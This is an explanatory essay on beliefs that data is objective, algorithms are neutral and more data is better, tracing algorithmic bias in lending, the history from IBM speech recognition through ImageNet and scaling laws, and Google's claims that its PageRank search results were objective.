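# Silicon Valley beliefs that data is objective and more data is better, and how they shape views of algorithmic bias

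## What the beliefs are and the terms needed to judge them

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats or serves groups of people differently in a way that people judge unfair. Researchers and journalists have reported it in software that scores defendants, ranks job applicants and recognises faces. How engineers explain such cases may depend on what they already think about data and algorithms. Many people in the technology industry have believed that data is a record of facts, that algorithms are neutral, and that more data is the way to make a system more accurate and fairer.

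### Three beliefs

The data-objectivity belief is that data records the world as it is, free of human choice. Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson, two scholars of media and literature, describe it in their introduction to *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* as an assumption that people rarely notice they are making. Because data comes before the argument starts, it looks like "the fundamental stuff of truth itself". They object that someone has to decide what to count before recording anything. For instance, turning a phone's activity into a variable such as "late-night calls" requires someone to decide when night begins.

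The algorithm-neutrality belief is that an algorithm's decision is free of prejudice because no person makes it. In *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), the philosopher Catherine Stinson sets out the usual argument for it, which is that algorithms are maths and maths is objective, so algorithms are morally neutral. Whether the conclusion is true depends on what "algorithm" means. If it means a piece of arithmetic, such as 2 + 2 = 4, the conclusion is true but uninteresting, since nobody thinks arithmetic is prejudiced. If it means a whole decision system, such as a police force's use of face recognition, the conclusion is plainly false. Stinson uses a meaning in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and in this sense the same rules can be harmless in one task and unfair in another.

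The more-data belief is that adding data improves a system, and its stronger form is that adding data also makes the system fairer. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, coined the phrase "Big Data fundamentalism" for the closely related idea that larger data sets bring people closer to objective truth (Benton Institute, *Why Big Data Is Not Truth*).

These beliefs support one another. If data is a faithful record and the algorithm adds nothing of its own, a system can go wrong only because it has too little data, and extra data is at worst redundant. Genevieve Smith, who interviewed developers of lending apps for *The Gendered Algorithm* (2025), writes that trust in the machine and trust in the data "go hand-in-hand", because an objective machine needs true inputs. Gitelman and Jackson warn that enthusiasm for more data can, in turn, become faith in its objectivity.

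Still, a person can give up one belief and keep another. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Stinson takes this reply as typical of a common view among AI researchers, who blame the data and not the algorithm. LeCun rejected the data-objectivity belief, at least for that data set, but kept something close to algorithm neutrality. He also proposed different data as the remedy, rather than more data.

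"Silicon Valley" here means both a set of companies, many of them based around San Francisco Bay, and an outlook that people associate with those companies. Smith also found this outlook among lenders in India. Not everyone inside the companies shares it. For example, Timnit Gebru, who argued against LeCun in the 2020 exchange, co-led Google's AI ethics team.

### How a loan-scoring app comes to be

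A machine-learning system finds its rules in past examples, while an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. One example is an app that reads data from people's phones and offers small loans to those with no credit history. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) use lending to catalogue the human choices behind such a system, which begin well before anyone trains it.

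The company starts by choosing a goal. An obvious one is to lend to people who will repay. Another is to lend to customers with a high lifetime value, which some app lenders estimate as the revenue they expect from interest, fees and repeat borrowing, minus the cost of winning and serving the customer. A borrower who always pays on time can rank above one who pays late and owes fees under the first goal, but below that borrower under the second. The company also decides what the app can offer. If the app can only approve or refuse a loan, it can't offer a refused applicant a longer, cheaper loan that they might have managed to repay.

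The training data are the examples from which the system learns. For a lender, these are past borrowers, and the company's earlier choices determine who they are. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that data from smartphone apps can under-represent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Lending itself creates a less obvious gap. A lender finds out whether someone repays only by making the loan, so the data include no outcomes for refused applicants and describe the people whom earlier rules favoured. Some app lenders address this by first making small loans more or less at random and recording who repays. The resulting data don't depend on earlier lending decisions, but they still cover only people who found and installed the app.

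The company then picks a label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. If the label is "repaid", someone has to decide whether a payment three weeks late counts. The company also picks variables, the facts about each person that go into the prediction, such as deposits, job type, and the number of finance apps on the phone. Many of these are proxies, meaning variables that carry information about something else. For example, the lender can't measure a person's reliability directly, so it uses the number of finance apps instead.

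Proxies can also include information that nobody asked for. Occupation, for example, carries information about gender. Gender is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination. Many lenders leave it out of the variables and regard the result as fair. Researchers call this view fairness through unawareness. Other choices of variable are openly moral. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, because of a judgement about how long a past failure should count against someone.

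Training is the stage where the algorithm-neutrality belief looks strongest, since no one steps in to favour anybody. The program searches for a rule *f* that turns a person's variables *x* into a prediction *f(x)*. It looks for the rule with the smallest average penalty over the *n* past borrowers,

(1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is the label of borrower *i* and *J* is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Even this formula contains a choice. It gives every borrower equal weight, so if 950 of 1,000 borrowers are men, men supply 95% of the terms, and a rule that fits men well and women badly can come out best. An engineer could weight the two groups equally instead.

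Testing can hide the problem. The company checks the rule on examples it held back from training. If those examples have the same mix of borrowers, a rule that is right for 96% of men and 60% of women would still score about 94% overall.

A predictive model usually outputs a probability, and someone must set a cut-off to turn it into a decision. If a repaid loan earns $10 and a default loses $90, the lender breaks even at a 10% risk of default, because 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. A lender with a charitable mission, or one trying to win customers quickly, might accept 15%. The right cut-off depends on the lender's goals, so it can't be determined from the borrowers' data alone.

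Finally, the company deploys the app, perhaps in a region or year unlike the one the training data came from. The people the app approves become the training examples for the next version.

People make choices at every stage, so the usual reason for believing in neutrality, that no person is involved, is wrong. The result could still be fair, because a lender could make all of these choices well.

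### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" causes as much confusion as "algorithm" does. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) treat bias as deviation from a standard, and note that the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another.

Statistical bias is error that consistently falls in one direction, whether or not anyone is treated unfairly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contrasts it with random error, which "balances out on the average". If an app predicts an average default risk of 12% for borrowers, and over many loans 10% of them default, its predictions are biased upward by two percentage points.

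Judging an algorithm biased requires a moral or legal standard as well as a measurement, and people disagree about the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* calls fairness contested. Some writers also use "algorithmic bias" more broadly. Abeba Birhane's entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2026) includes inaccurate performance that differs by group, which can make the broader and narrower senses hard to distinguish.

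A loan app can have statistical bias without treating one group worse than another. Suppose its training data come from a recession, so it overstates everyone's risk by two points. It refuses too many people, and the lender loses business. But if men's and women's risks are distributed in the same way, it wrongly refuses the same share of each.

Now suppose that employers pay women less for the same work, that lower pay leads to missed payments, and that 12% of women and 8% of men default. (These figures are invented; the lenders Smith interviewed said women repay better.) The app predicts these rates exactly, and its 10% cut-off turns away more women than men. It has no statistical bias, but many people would call it unfair because their employers' discrimination now also makes it harder for women to borrow. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "societal bias" for accurate data that reflect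 an objectionable state of affairs. A lender might answer that it has measured the risk correctly and that the injustice lies with the employers. More accurate measurement would not settle that argument, since the two sides already agree on the numbers.

The two senses often coincide. Mitchell and colleagues note that some lenders' records count only loans from formal banks, and that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more from informal sources. An app that uses these records can overstate immigrant applicants' risk, which is a statistical error, and refuse them loans they would have repaid, which looks unfair by almost any standard.

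Unfairness can arise without any training data. In 2020, Stinson recounts, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order of surname, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z waited an extra two weeks for lessons, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian. The first letter of a surname was a proxy for race. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. Every name on the boards' lists was correct, so the unfairness did not come from errors in the data. Whether alphabetical order is unfair depends on what it is used to allocate. Stinson once supervised an exam where it had seated about 80 students with Z surnames together, all but one of them Asian, but this disadvantaged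 no one because the desks and lighting were as good there as anywhere else.

### Three meanings of "more data"

In a spreadsheet of the lender's data, each row is a past borrower and each column is a variable. "More data" can mean more examples (extra rows), more variables about each person (extra columns), or better coverage of groups (rows for the kinds of people who were missing or barely included).

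More examples need not bring better coverage. A lender with 10,000 borrowers, 2,000 of them women, might grow to a million borrowers through the same smartphone app and advertising. With about 200,000 women in its data, its predictions for women would probably become steadier, but the data would still include nobody without a smartphone. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) note that millions of pieces of data need not be random or representative. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers have used widely to train image software. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

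More variables can fill a gap in the data, as when a record of repayments to informal lenders helps immigrant applicants whose creditworthiness bank records understate. Extra variables also bring in new proxies for gender or race, and patterns that arise by chance. boyd and Crawford cite a demonstration that butter production in Bangladesh correlated strongly with the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. Adding variables can even reverse the ranking of two applicants, so that the one who was rated riskier is now rated safer.

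Suresh and Guttag illustrate coverage with an invented story about two engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women until there are as many women as men, and the detector improves because it had lacked examples. Her colleague has a program that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it rarely recommends women. He also collects many more examples of women, but nothing changes. His program had learned to predict the raters' opinions, and the added examples were labeled with the same raters' opinions. Extra columns would not have fixed that label either, because he needed a better measure of who was qualified.

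### Held, true, or effective

Critics and the technology industry disagree about whether people hold these beliefs. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, answered Crawford's criticism with *Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth*, which called big data "just a tool". Interviews, surveys and public statements are the right evidence of what people believe, though some statements are advertising and some employees repeat the company line. This evidence cannot show whether the beliefs are true. Even if a thousand engineers agree that more data makes hiring software fairer, more data still won't fix the software of the engineer with the slanted ratings. Judging whether the beliefs are true requires statistical theory, experiments that change the data and measure the result, and audits of working systems.

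The effects of these beliefs are the hardest to establish, because the same design can have several causes. A lender may leave gender out of its app because it believes a machine without that information must be fair, or because the law forbids using it. One executive told Smith that in India the reason was the law, so a change of mind at that company might not change its software.

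## How collecting more data became a rule in computing

The belief that more data is better grew out of speech recognition research that began at IBM in 1972. Over the next fifty years, researchers working on translation, images and language models repeatedly found that simple methods with a lot of data outperformed clever methods with less. Those findings were about average accuracy, and the claim that more data also makes a system fairer came later.

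### IBM's speech recogniser

In 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) began paying university and company teams to build computers that could understand speech. Most teams relied on stored templates of sounds and hand-written rules. IBM started its own Continuous Speech Recognition group a few months later. Its leader, the information theorist Frederick Jelinek, treated the task as a problem of probability.

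Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives the formula that the group used. When the computer records a signal *A*, it looks for the string of words *W* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that signal. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. "I want to leave" and "I want two leave" sound the same, so only the second factor can separate them. It is much lower for "I want two leave" because people hardly ever say that.

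For the first factor, the group used a hidden Markov model, which treats a recording as the output of a chain of hidden states that correspond roughly to stages in pronouncing a word. The next state in the chain depends only on the current one. IBM's program cut the signal into hundredths of a second and replaced each piece with one of 200 symbols. It used recordings of known sentences to estimate how likely each state was to produce each symbol and to lead to each possible next state. As Xiaochang Li recounts in an excerpt from *Divination Engines*, the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov introduced this kind of chain in 1906 and later tried it out on the letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

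The model let the group ignore how the tongue and lips make sounds, what the speaker meant, and why one sound follows another. It required only counts of how often things happened. The program still used some knowledge of language, in the form of a pronouncing dictionary that listed the sounds in each word.

For the second factor, the group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. If "I want" appears 1,000 times in the training text and "to" comes next 600 times, the estimate for "to" is 0.6. A sequence that never appears in the text gets a probability of zero, so the recogniser will make a mistake when somebody says it. The group reduced this problem by mixing in the frequencies of word pairs and single words. But its vocabulary of 5,000 words could form 125 billion three-word sequences, and even if most of those are nonsense, the group always had a reason to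 want more text.

In its description of Li's research, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science sums up the group's new direction with the slogan "There's no data like more data." The slogan may have come after the practice, since KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, attributes it to Robert Mercer, a physicist in the group, in 1985.

Jelinek also had a reputation for crediting the group's success to firing all the linguists, a remark that *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), the abstract of a talk on this history, calls infamous. But in Jelinek's later account, three linguists on loan to the group went back to their old department, and the group kept looking for a way to use grammar. In 1987 it commissioned Lancaster University to mark up the grammatical structure of many English sentences. Jelinek writes that the group wanted "quantity, possibly at some expense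 of quality", and believed the annotators' mistakes would cancel out.

That belief is reasonable if the mistakes are random. But if all the annotators misread a construction in the same way, the error is a statistical bias, and collecting more of their work adds more of the same error.

### Methods that came before the data

In *Divination Engines* (2026), a history of language processing, Li argues that researchers developed methods for using large amounts of data before they had the data. Green (2026), reviewing the book in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, quotes Li's statement that IBM's techniques "were adopted before there was the data to implement them", and that they helped to create the demand for data. Li attributes this to IBM's commercial interests. The company wanted customers to need more powerful computers, and brute-force methods would require them.

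Jelinek's recollections support part of this. IBM's managers worried that computers would soon be as powerful as anyone needed and that business would dry up. Somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a lot of computing power. This explains why IBM paid for speech research, but not why the group chose statistics over rules. Jelinek's explanation for that choice is that he and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written their doctoral theses in information theory.

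IBM's resources did matter once the group had chosen. Its researchers told Li they owed much of their success to having more computing power and more text than anyone else. Li's essay *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes where the text came from. During a federal antitrust case against IBM that ran from 1969 to 1982, the company filled a warehouse with keypunch operators, who typed over 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards. The speech group reused the testimony as a training corpus of about 100 million words. When members of the group turned to machine translation in 1987, they used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which existed in English and French.

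Testimony and parliamentary debates were the texts that institutions had already paid to record. Nobody had picked them as a fair sample of how people use English.

The demand then produced suppliers, in the order Li describes. Also in 1987, Jelinek went to DARPA to argue that the United States needed a large shared collection of text. This eventually led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which began in 1992. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the consortium was meant to fix a shortage of shareable data that was holding research back.

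### Shared tests

Outside IBM, many researchers disliked the approach. When the group submitted its first translation results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected the paper with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science."

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing people in speech recognition to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems and nobody learned anything from the results. Liberman (2010) says in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary, that this letter and an earlier report by a committee Pierce led stopped most American research on speech recognition and machine translation.

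When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, he had to show sceptics that the money was buying progress. He adopted what became known as the common task method. Every team received the same training examples, and a program scored every team's system on the same test examples, using a measure fixed in advance. One senior researcher told the interviewers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) that earlier demonstrations had succeeded if they astonished the people watching.

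Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but Liberman lists several advantages. Newcomers could join in because DARPA supplied a clear task and the data for it. Steadily improving scores justified decades of funding before anyone had a successful product. Small gains accumulated until speech recognition and translation became usable, which many well-informed people had not expected. The meetings also changed some opponents' minds. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls being sure in 1984 that Jelinek's approach "could not possibly be useful". He came to accept it after meeting Jelinek regularly at DARPA events.

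According to Green, Li argues that the statistical systems had an advantage because they were the easiest kind to test, and not simply because they were the most effective. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that Koch and Peterson make a similar argument about the later success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They think it pushed out rival methods partly because researchers can reliably raise its benchmark scores by making everything bigger.

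However, a shared test does not by itself reward collecting more data. If every team has to train on the same examples, a team can win only with a better algorithm. The tests helped spread statistical methods, but they also gave researchers a reason not to enlarge their training data, and for years many did not.

### A billion words, then a trillion

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, noticed that the average training set in papers at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora had hardly grown between 1995 and 2000, although the web already held hundreds of billions of words. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001), they tested the effect of larger training sets.

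Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "their" and "there" or "its" and "it's". They hid the word and had each program guess it from the words nearby. Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right word. They could therefore train five kinds of program on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and test them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

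The accuracy of the best known method kept rising past a million words of training data, where its learning curve had seemed to be levelling off. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew tenfold, up to a billion words, though one of the five programs could not handle more than 100 million. The worst program trained on about 20 million words was more accurate than the best program trained on one million. A very simple program that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion.

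These results undermined the many papers showing that a new algorithm was slightly better than older ones on a small standard data set. Banko and Brill suggested that the field put more effort into enlarging its data sets. But a curve of this shape means that each gain requires ten times as much data as the one before. The British speech researcher R. K. Moore was raising the same problem for speech systems in the title of a paper, *There's No Data Like More Data (but when will enough be enough?)*.

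Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the mistakes that one program still made after training on a billion words. They judged that more data might fix 57% of them, because the sentence contained an informative word that was missing from the training text. More text would not have fixed another 42%, because the program used only nearby words and those words did not determine the answer. The remaining 1% were errors in the newspaper.

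The best-known statement of the more-data belief came eight years later from Google. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) wrote that "simple models and a lot of data" always beat complicated models with less data. Google had released word counts from a trillion words of web text in 2006. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but the researchers thought its size more than made up for this. They also cited a program that fills gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did badly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on but well when it had millions.

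*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, published in 2009, advised readers to "go out and gather some data". Its argument was narrower than Chris Anderson's claim a year earlier, in *The End of Theory*, that data was making scientific theory obsolete. The paper was mainly about language, and it explained why translation and speech recognition had gone so well. People translate documents and transcribe speech every day, which creates enormous records of exactly the behaviour engineers want to copy.

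The explanation is good, and it also shows where the advice to collect more data could go wrong. Translation systems are meant to copy what people did, but copying is a good idea in hiring only if those people judged well. The raters in Suresh and Guttag's story had judged badly.

### ImageNet

Computer vision researchers began using large data sets later than language researchers did. In the early 2000s they often worked with a few thousand pictures at most, and wrote programs by hand to pick out useful features. Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, wanted to collect pictures of every kind of object. Senior colleagues advised against the project, and her applications for federal funding failed.

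*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) describes how Li's team built ImageNet. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, then typed the words into search engines and downloaded the pictures. Only about 10% of the results showed the right thing, so people had to check them. Students would have needed 19 years to do this, so the team used 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The finished collection had over 14 million pictures in about 20,000 categories. Its main predecessor had fewer than 20,000 pictures in 20 categories.

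From 2010 the team ran an annual competition on 1,000 of the categories, using the 1.2 million pictures described earlier as the training set. For two years the winners used traditional methods. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won with a neural network. It had the right answer among its five guesses for about 85% of the test pictures, compared with 74% for the runner-up. Neural networks were not new, but this one had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and earlier image collections had been far too small to set that many.

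ImageNet was probably the most persuasive success yet for the belief that more data is better. Other researchers began building equivalents for music, three-dimensional shapes and much else. Gupta (2017) wrote in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that computer vision models had grown much bigger but data sets had not kept pace. Google built an internal collection of 300 million pictures and got record results from it.

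Denton and colleagues do not dispute these results, but they criticize the team for assuming that a picture has one correct label which anyone can see at a glance. Because of this assumption, the team treated the workers as interchangeable and settled disagreements by majority vote. This works well enough for a picture of a bicycle, but WordNet's categories for people included "bad person" and several sexual insults, and workers had attached these to photographs of strangers. After an art project drew attention to the labels in 2019, the team removed about half of the pictures of people. Collecting more pictures could not have solved the problem, because the fault was in the list of categories.

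Denton and colleagues based their history on about fifteen talks, papers and articles, mostly by ImageNet's creators. These sources are good evidence of how leading researchers justified their work, but weaker evidence of what most people in the field believed.

### Scaling laws

By 2020 researchers could use a formula to estimate how much extra data would improve a language model. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. A model's loss measures how bad its predictions are on average. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly and predictably as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text, or the computing power.

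Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this equation:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. More data reduces only the last term. Doubling the data cuts that term by about 18%, and ten times as much data cuts it by about 48%. The second term shrinks only if the model gets bigger. The first term, 1.69, never shrinks, because even a perfect model could not always predict what a writer will say next. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got the same form with somewhat different numbers.

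OpenAI's 2020 results had suggested that a developer with more computing power should spend most of it on a bigger model. DeepMind's results suggested increasing model size and the amount of data in equal proportion. To test this, DeepMind compared two models that took about the same computing power to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's equation predicts a slightly lower loss for Chinchilla (about 1.94) than for Gopher (about 1.99), and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests.

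A developer could now estimate how much a model would improve with more data before paying for that data. The belief that more data is better now had strong support. But *L* is an average over all the text, like the average penalty in the loan-scoring example. Suppose 1% of the text is in a particular dialect. If the loss rises by 1 on the dialect and falls by 0.05 on everything else, the average still falls.

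### Choosing and rewriting the data

The equation counts all tokens equally, but developers treat some as more useful than others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published little about their training data, so the clearest evidence comes from organisations that release their models or data sets.

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the company Hugging Face started with 15 trillion tokens of web text. They had a language model rate about 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a second program to imitate the ratings, and used that program to remove more than 90% of the text. Models trained on the remaining text did better on school-style tests than models trained on the same number of tokens from the full collection. On one set of science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

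In 2025 the largest Chinese developers were combining volume with this kind of selection. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as for the previous version. Some of the data was synthetic, including textbooks, questions with answers, and computer code written by Alibaba's earlier models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that a model trained once on each of ten rephrasings of a set of factual texts answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original texts.

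Developers still wanted more data in 2025, but they no longer acted as though any data was good enough. Their selectiveness fits poorly with the belief that data is objective. Someone has to decide which text counts as educational, and a model trained on that text learns from material that people and other models selected or wrote for it.

### From accuracy to fairness

IBM counted misrecognised words, Banko and Brill counted correct guesses, and the scaling laws predict average loss. None of this work measured whether errors affected one group of people more than another, so it could not show that more data makes a system fairer.

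Denton and colleagues describe how researchers extended the claim to image systems that failed on particular groups. Researchers often attributed these failures to having too few pictures of the group, and proposed collecting more. The earliest examples that Denton and colleagues cite are from 2017 and include proposals to gather pictures from around the world, especially from developing countries, though the idea may well be older. They place Yann LeCun's position in the 2020 dispute over the Obama photograph in the same tradition, because he treated the problem as one of missing data, while Timnit Gebru pointed to wider criticisms of how people use computer vision.

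The newer claim is about coverage, although it resembles the older one. Banko and Brill added more text of the same general kind, while the fairness proposals call for pictures of people the collection had left out, which may need only a modest amount of data. The scaling results don't support those proposals, because they show how average accuracy changes when the whole collection grows.

Li warns in Issues in Science and Technology that gathering more data about marginalised groups can make it easier to exploit them. Denton and colleagues worry that if fairness depends on having enough data, only the companies that already hold the most data can make a system fair, and others will think only those companies are qualified to criticise it.

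## How technology companies came to call data and algorithms objective

The IBM speech researchers who wanted more data were trying to reduce errors and had little reason to persuade the public that their data was objective. Companies that ranked websites or scored people had a reason to claim objectivity, because their software affected outsiders who could not inspect it. By 2004 Google was telling the public that its search results were objective and that automation protected those results from human interference. Critics later treated such statements as signs of an ideology, and some people in the industry replied that nobody held it.

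### Why institutions turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that officials replace their own judgement with calculation because it protects them when outsiders distrust them, rather than because it works better. An engineer who recommends a dam based on long experience may be suspected of favouring somebody, but if the recommendation comes from a fixed formula, the engineer can reply that anyone else would have reached the same result.

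Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. In 1936 Congress required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's estimates, and the Corps responded with increasingly detailed rules for valuing benefits in money. French state engineers also calculated, but they kept more freedom to use their own judgement. Porter attributes this freedom to their secure position as an elite.

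Photography seemed to offer a different way to remove human judgment. Gitelman and Jackson draw on the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who call this ideal "mechanical objectivity" and date its dominance in science to the middle of the nineteenth century. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of the inventors of photography, titled a book of photographs *The Pencil of Nature*, as if light drew the pictures and no artist were needed. But a photographer still decides where to stand and what to leave out of the frame. The belief that algorithms are neutral has the same weakness, because people still set up the program.

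### The ideals of Silicon Valley

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) is the best-known account of Silicon Valley's outlook, though it has little to do with data. It argued that writers, hackers, capitalists and artists on the American West Coast had merged the hippies' hopes for personal freedom with a businessman's faith in markets. Technological determinism, the belief that new technology will produce a certain kind of society whatever anyone decides, held the two together. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that one editor at the magazine *Wired* thought the invisible hand of the market and Darwinian evolution were the same thing. They replied that the US government had paid for most of the internet's first twenty years.

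Their essay does not mention a belief that data or algorithms are objective. It is only indirectly relevant to that belief, since a person who thinks of technology as a force of nature has less reason to ask who designed it and for whose benefit. It was also written by critics. In a published conversation with Schneider, Barbrook recalls that he and his co-author wrote it for themselves while setting up a master's course in London, and calls its success "really bizarre". The journalist David Hudson objected at the time that people in the industry held many different views and that *Wired* did not speak for all of them.

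Giannella, who grew up in Silicon Valley, argues in *Morality and the Idea of Progress in Silicon Valley* that companies there want to claim they are making the world better, but their customers and investors disagree about what "better" means. A company that picked one group's morals could not serve everybody. Companies therefore look for measures that seem objective because they seem to need no moral argument, such as efficiency or return on investment, and treat a rise in those measures as progress.

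Giannella's example is Brian Mayer, who booked tables at San Francisco restaurants under false names and sold the reservations. Mayer answered critics by asking whether the service could be unethical if people willingly paid for it. The number of paying customers is accurate, but it doesn't include the people who could no longer get a table without paying. Porter's engineers and Giannella's entrepreneurs both used numbers to avoid an argument about values, though the engineers did so under attack and the entrepreneurs mostly to reach a larger market.

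Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, went inside the companies. They interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at technology firms, or had made it a personal mission, all at firms with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. They also attended meetings and industry events. They describe three ideas that kept returning in these conversations:

- Meritocracy is the idea that people in the industry succeeded because they were the most able. It encourages companies to trust their own engineers to spot ethical problems, and to dismiss politicians who get technical details wrong.
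- Technological solutionism is the idea that a social problem has a technical fix. It encourages companies to look for a checklist or a software tool that will settle an ethical question once and for all.
- Market fundamentalism is the idea that the market will reward the best products. It limits ethics work to whatever doesn't cost too much.

One engineer told them flatly that the industry claims to be a meritocracy and is not, but they found such remarks rare.

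These ideas could make the belief that data is objective more attractive. A meritocracy needs an impartial measure of merit, and a technical fix for bias needs a problem that an engineer can measure. But somebody can hold one of these ideas without thinking that data is a plain record of facts. In the interviews, a management consultant said that a company is "not going to have an issue with the AI" if its data is "all good". The consultant's conditions included curating the data, checking it for fairness and correcting for negative bias. This view is solutionist, but it assumes that data often starts out flawed.

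These interviews are limited evidence because the interviewees work on ethics and have probably thought about bias more than most of their colleagues have. Their descriptions of those colleagues are useful but second-hand.

### Google's search results

When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, Larry Page wrote in its *Founders' IPO Letter* that Google's search results were "unbiased and objective". He added in the same sentence that Google did not accept payment for them, and later compared the company to a newspaper whose advertisers don't influence its articles. "Objective" here mostly means that nobody paid for the results. A newspaper can meet that standard while its editors still make many choices about what goes on the front page.

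In *Our Search*, a page on its website in February 2004, Google called its search "honest and objective" and said that its "complex, automated methods make human tampering with our results extremely difficult". This comes close to the belief that algorithms are neutral, because Google gave the absence of people as a reason to trust the ranking.

At the centre of those automated methods was PageRank, which treats a link from one page to another as a vote. In the version that Page and Sergey Brin published in 1998, the score of a page *A* is

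score(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × Σ score(*T*)/links(*T*),

where the sum covers every page *T* that links to *A*, links(*T*) is the number of links on that page, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose two pages link to *A*. One has a score of 6 and contains three links, so it contributes 2. The other has a score of 1 and contains ten links, so it contributes 0.1. The score of *A* is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 2.1, or about 1.94.

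PageRank can score a web page without anyone at Google having an opinion about it. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin had to decide that a link counts as a vote, and this is often wrong. A newspaper that links to a website to condemn it raises that website's score in the same way as an admirer does.

Google had already described PageRank differently in court. SearchKing, a company that sold advertising based on websites' PageRank scores, sued Google in 2002 after its own score fell. DWW's *Google's PageRanks Protected by Freedom of Speech* reports that Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PageRanks were opinions protected by the First Amendment. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma agreed and found the rankings "fundamentally subjective in nature", according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*. The case summary at Internet Library notes that Google also conceded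 it had deliberately lowered SearchKing's score below what its normal algorithm would have produced.

Google may have had a good reason to lower the site's score, since a trade based on PageRank would encourage people to manipulate it. Still, someone had to judge that the site deserved a lower score. In June 2004 Google told website owners that no one at the company had adjusted results by hand "to boost the ranking of a site". Taken literally, that statement did not rule out lowering a site's ranking by hand.

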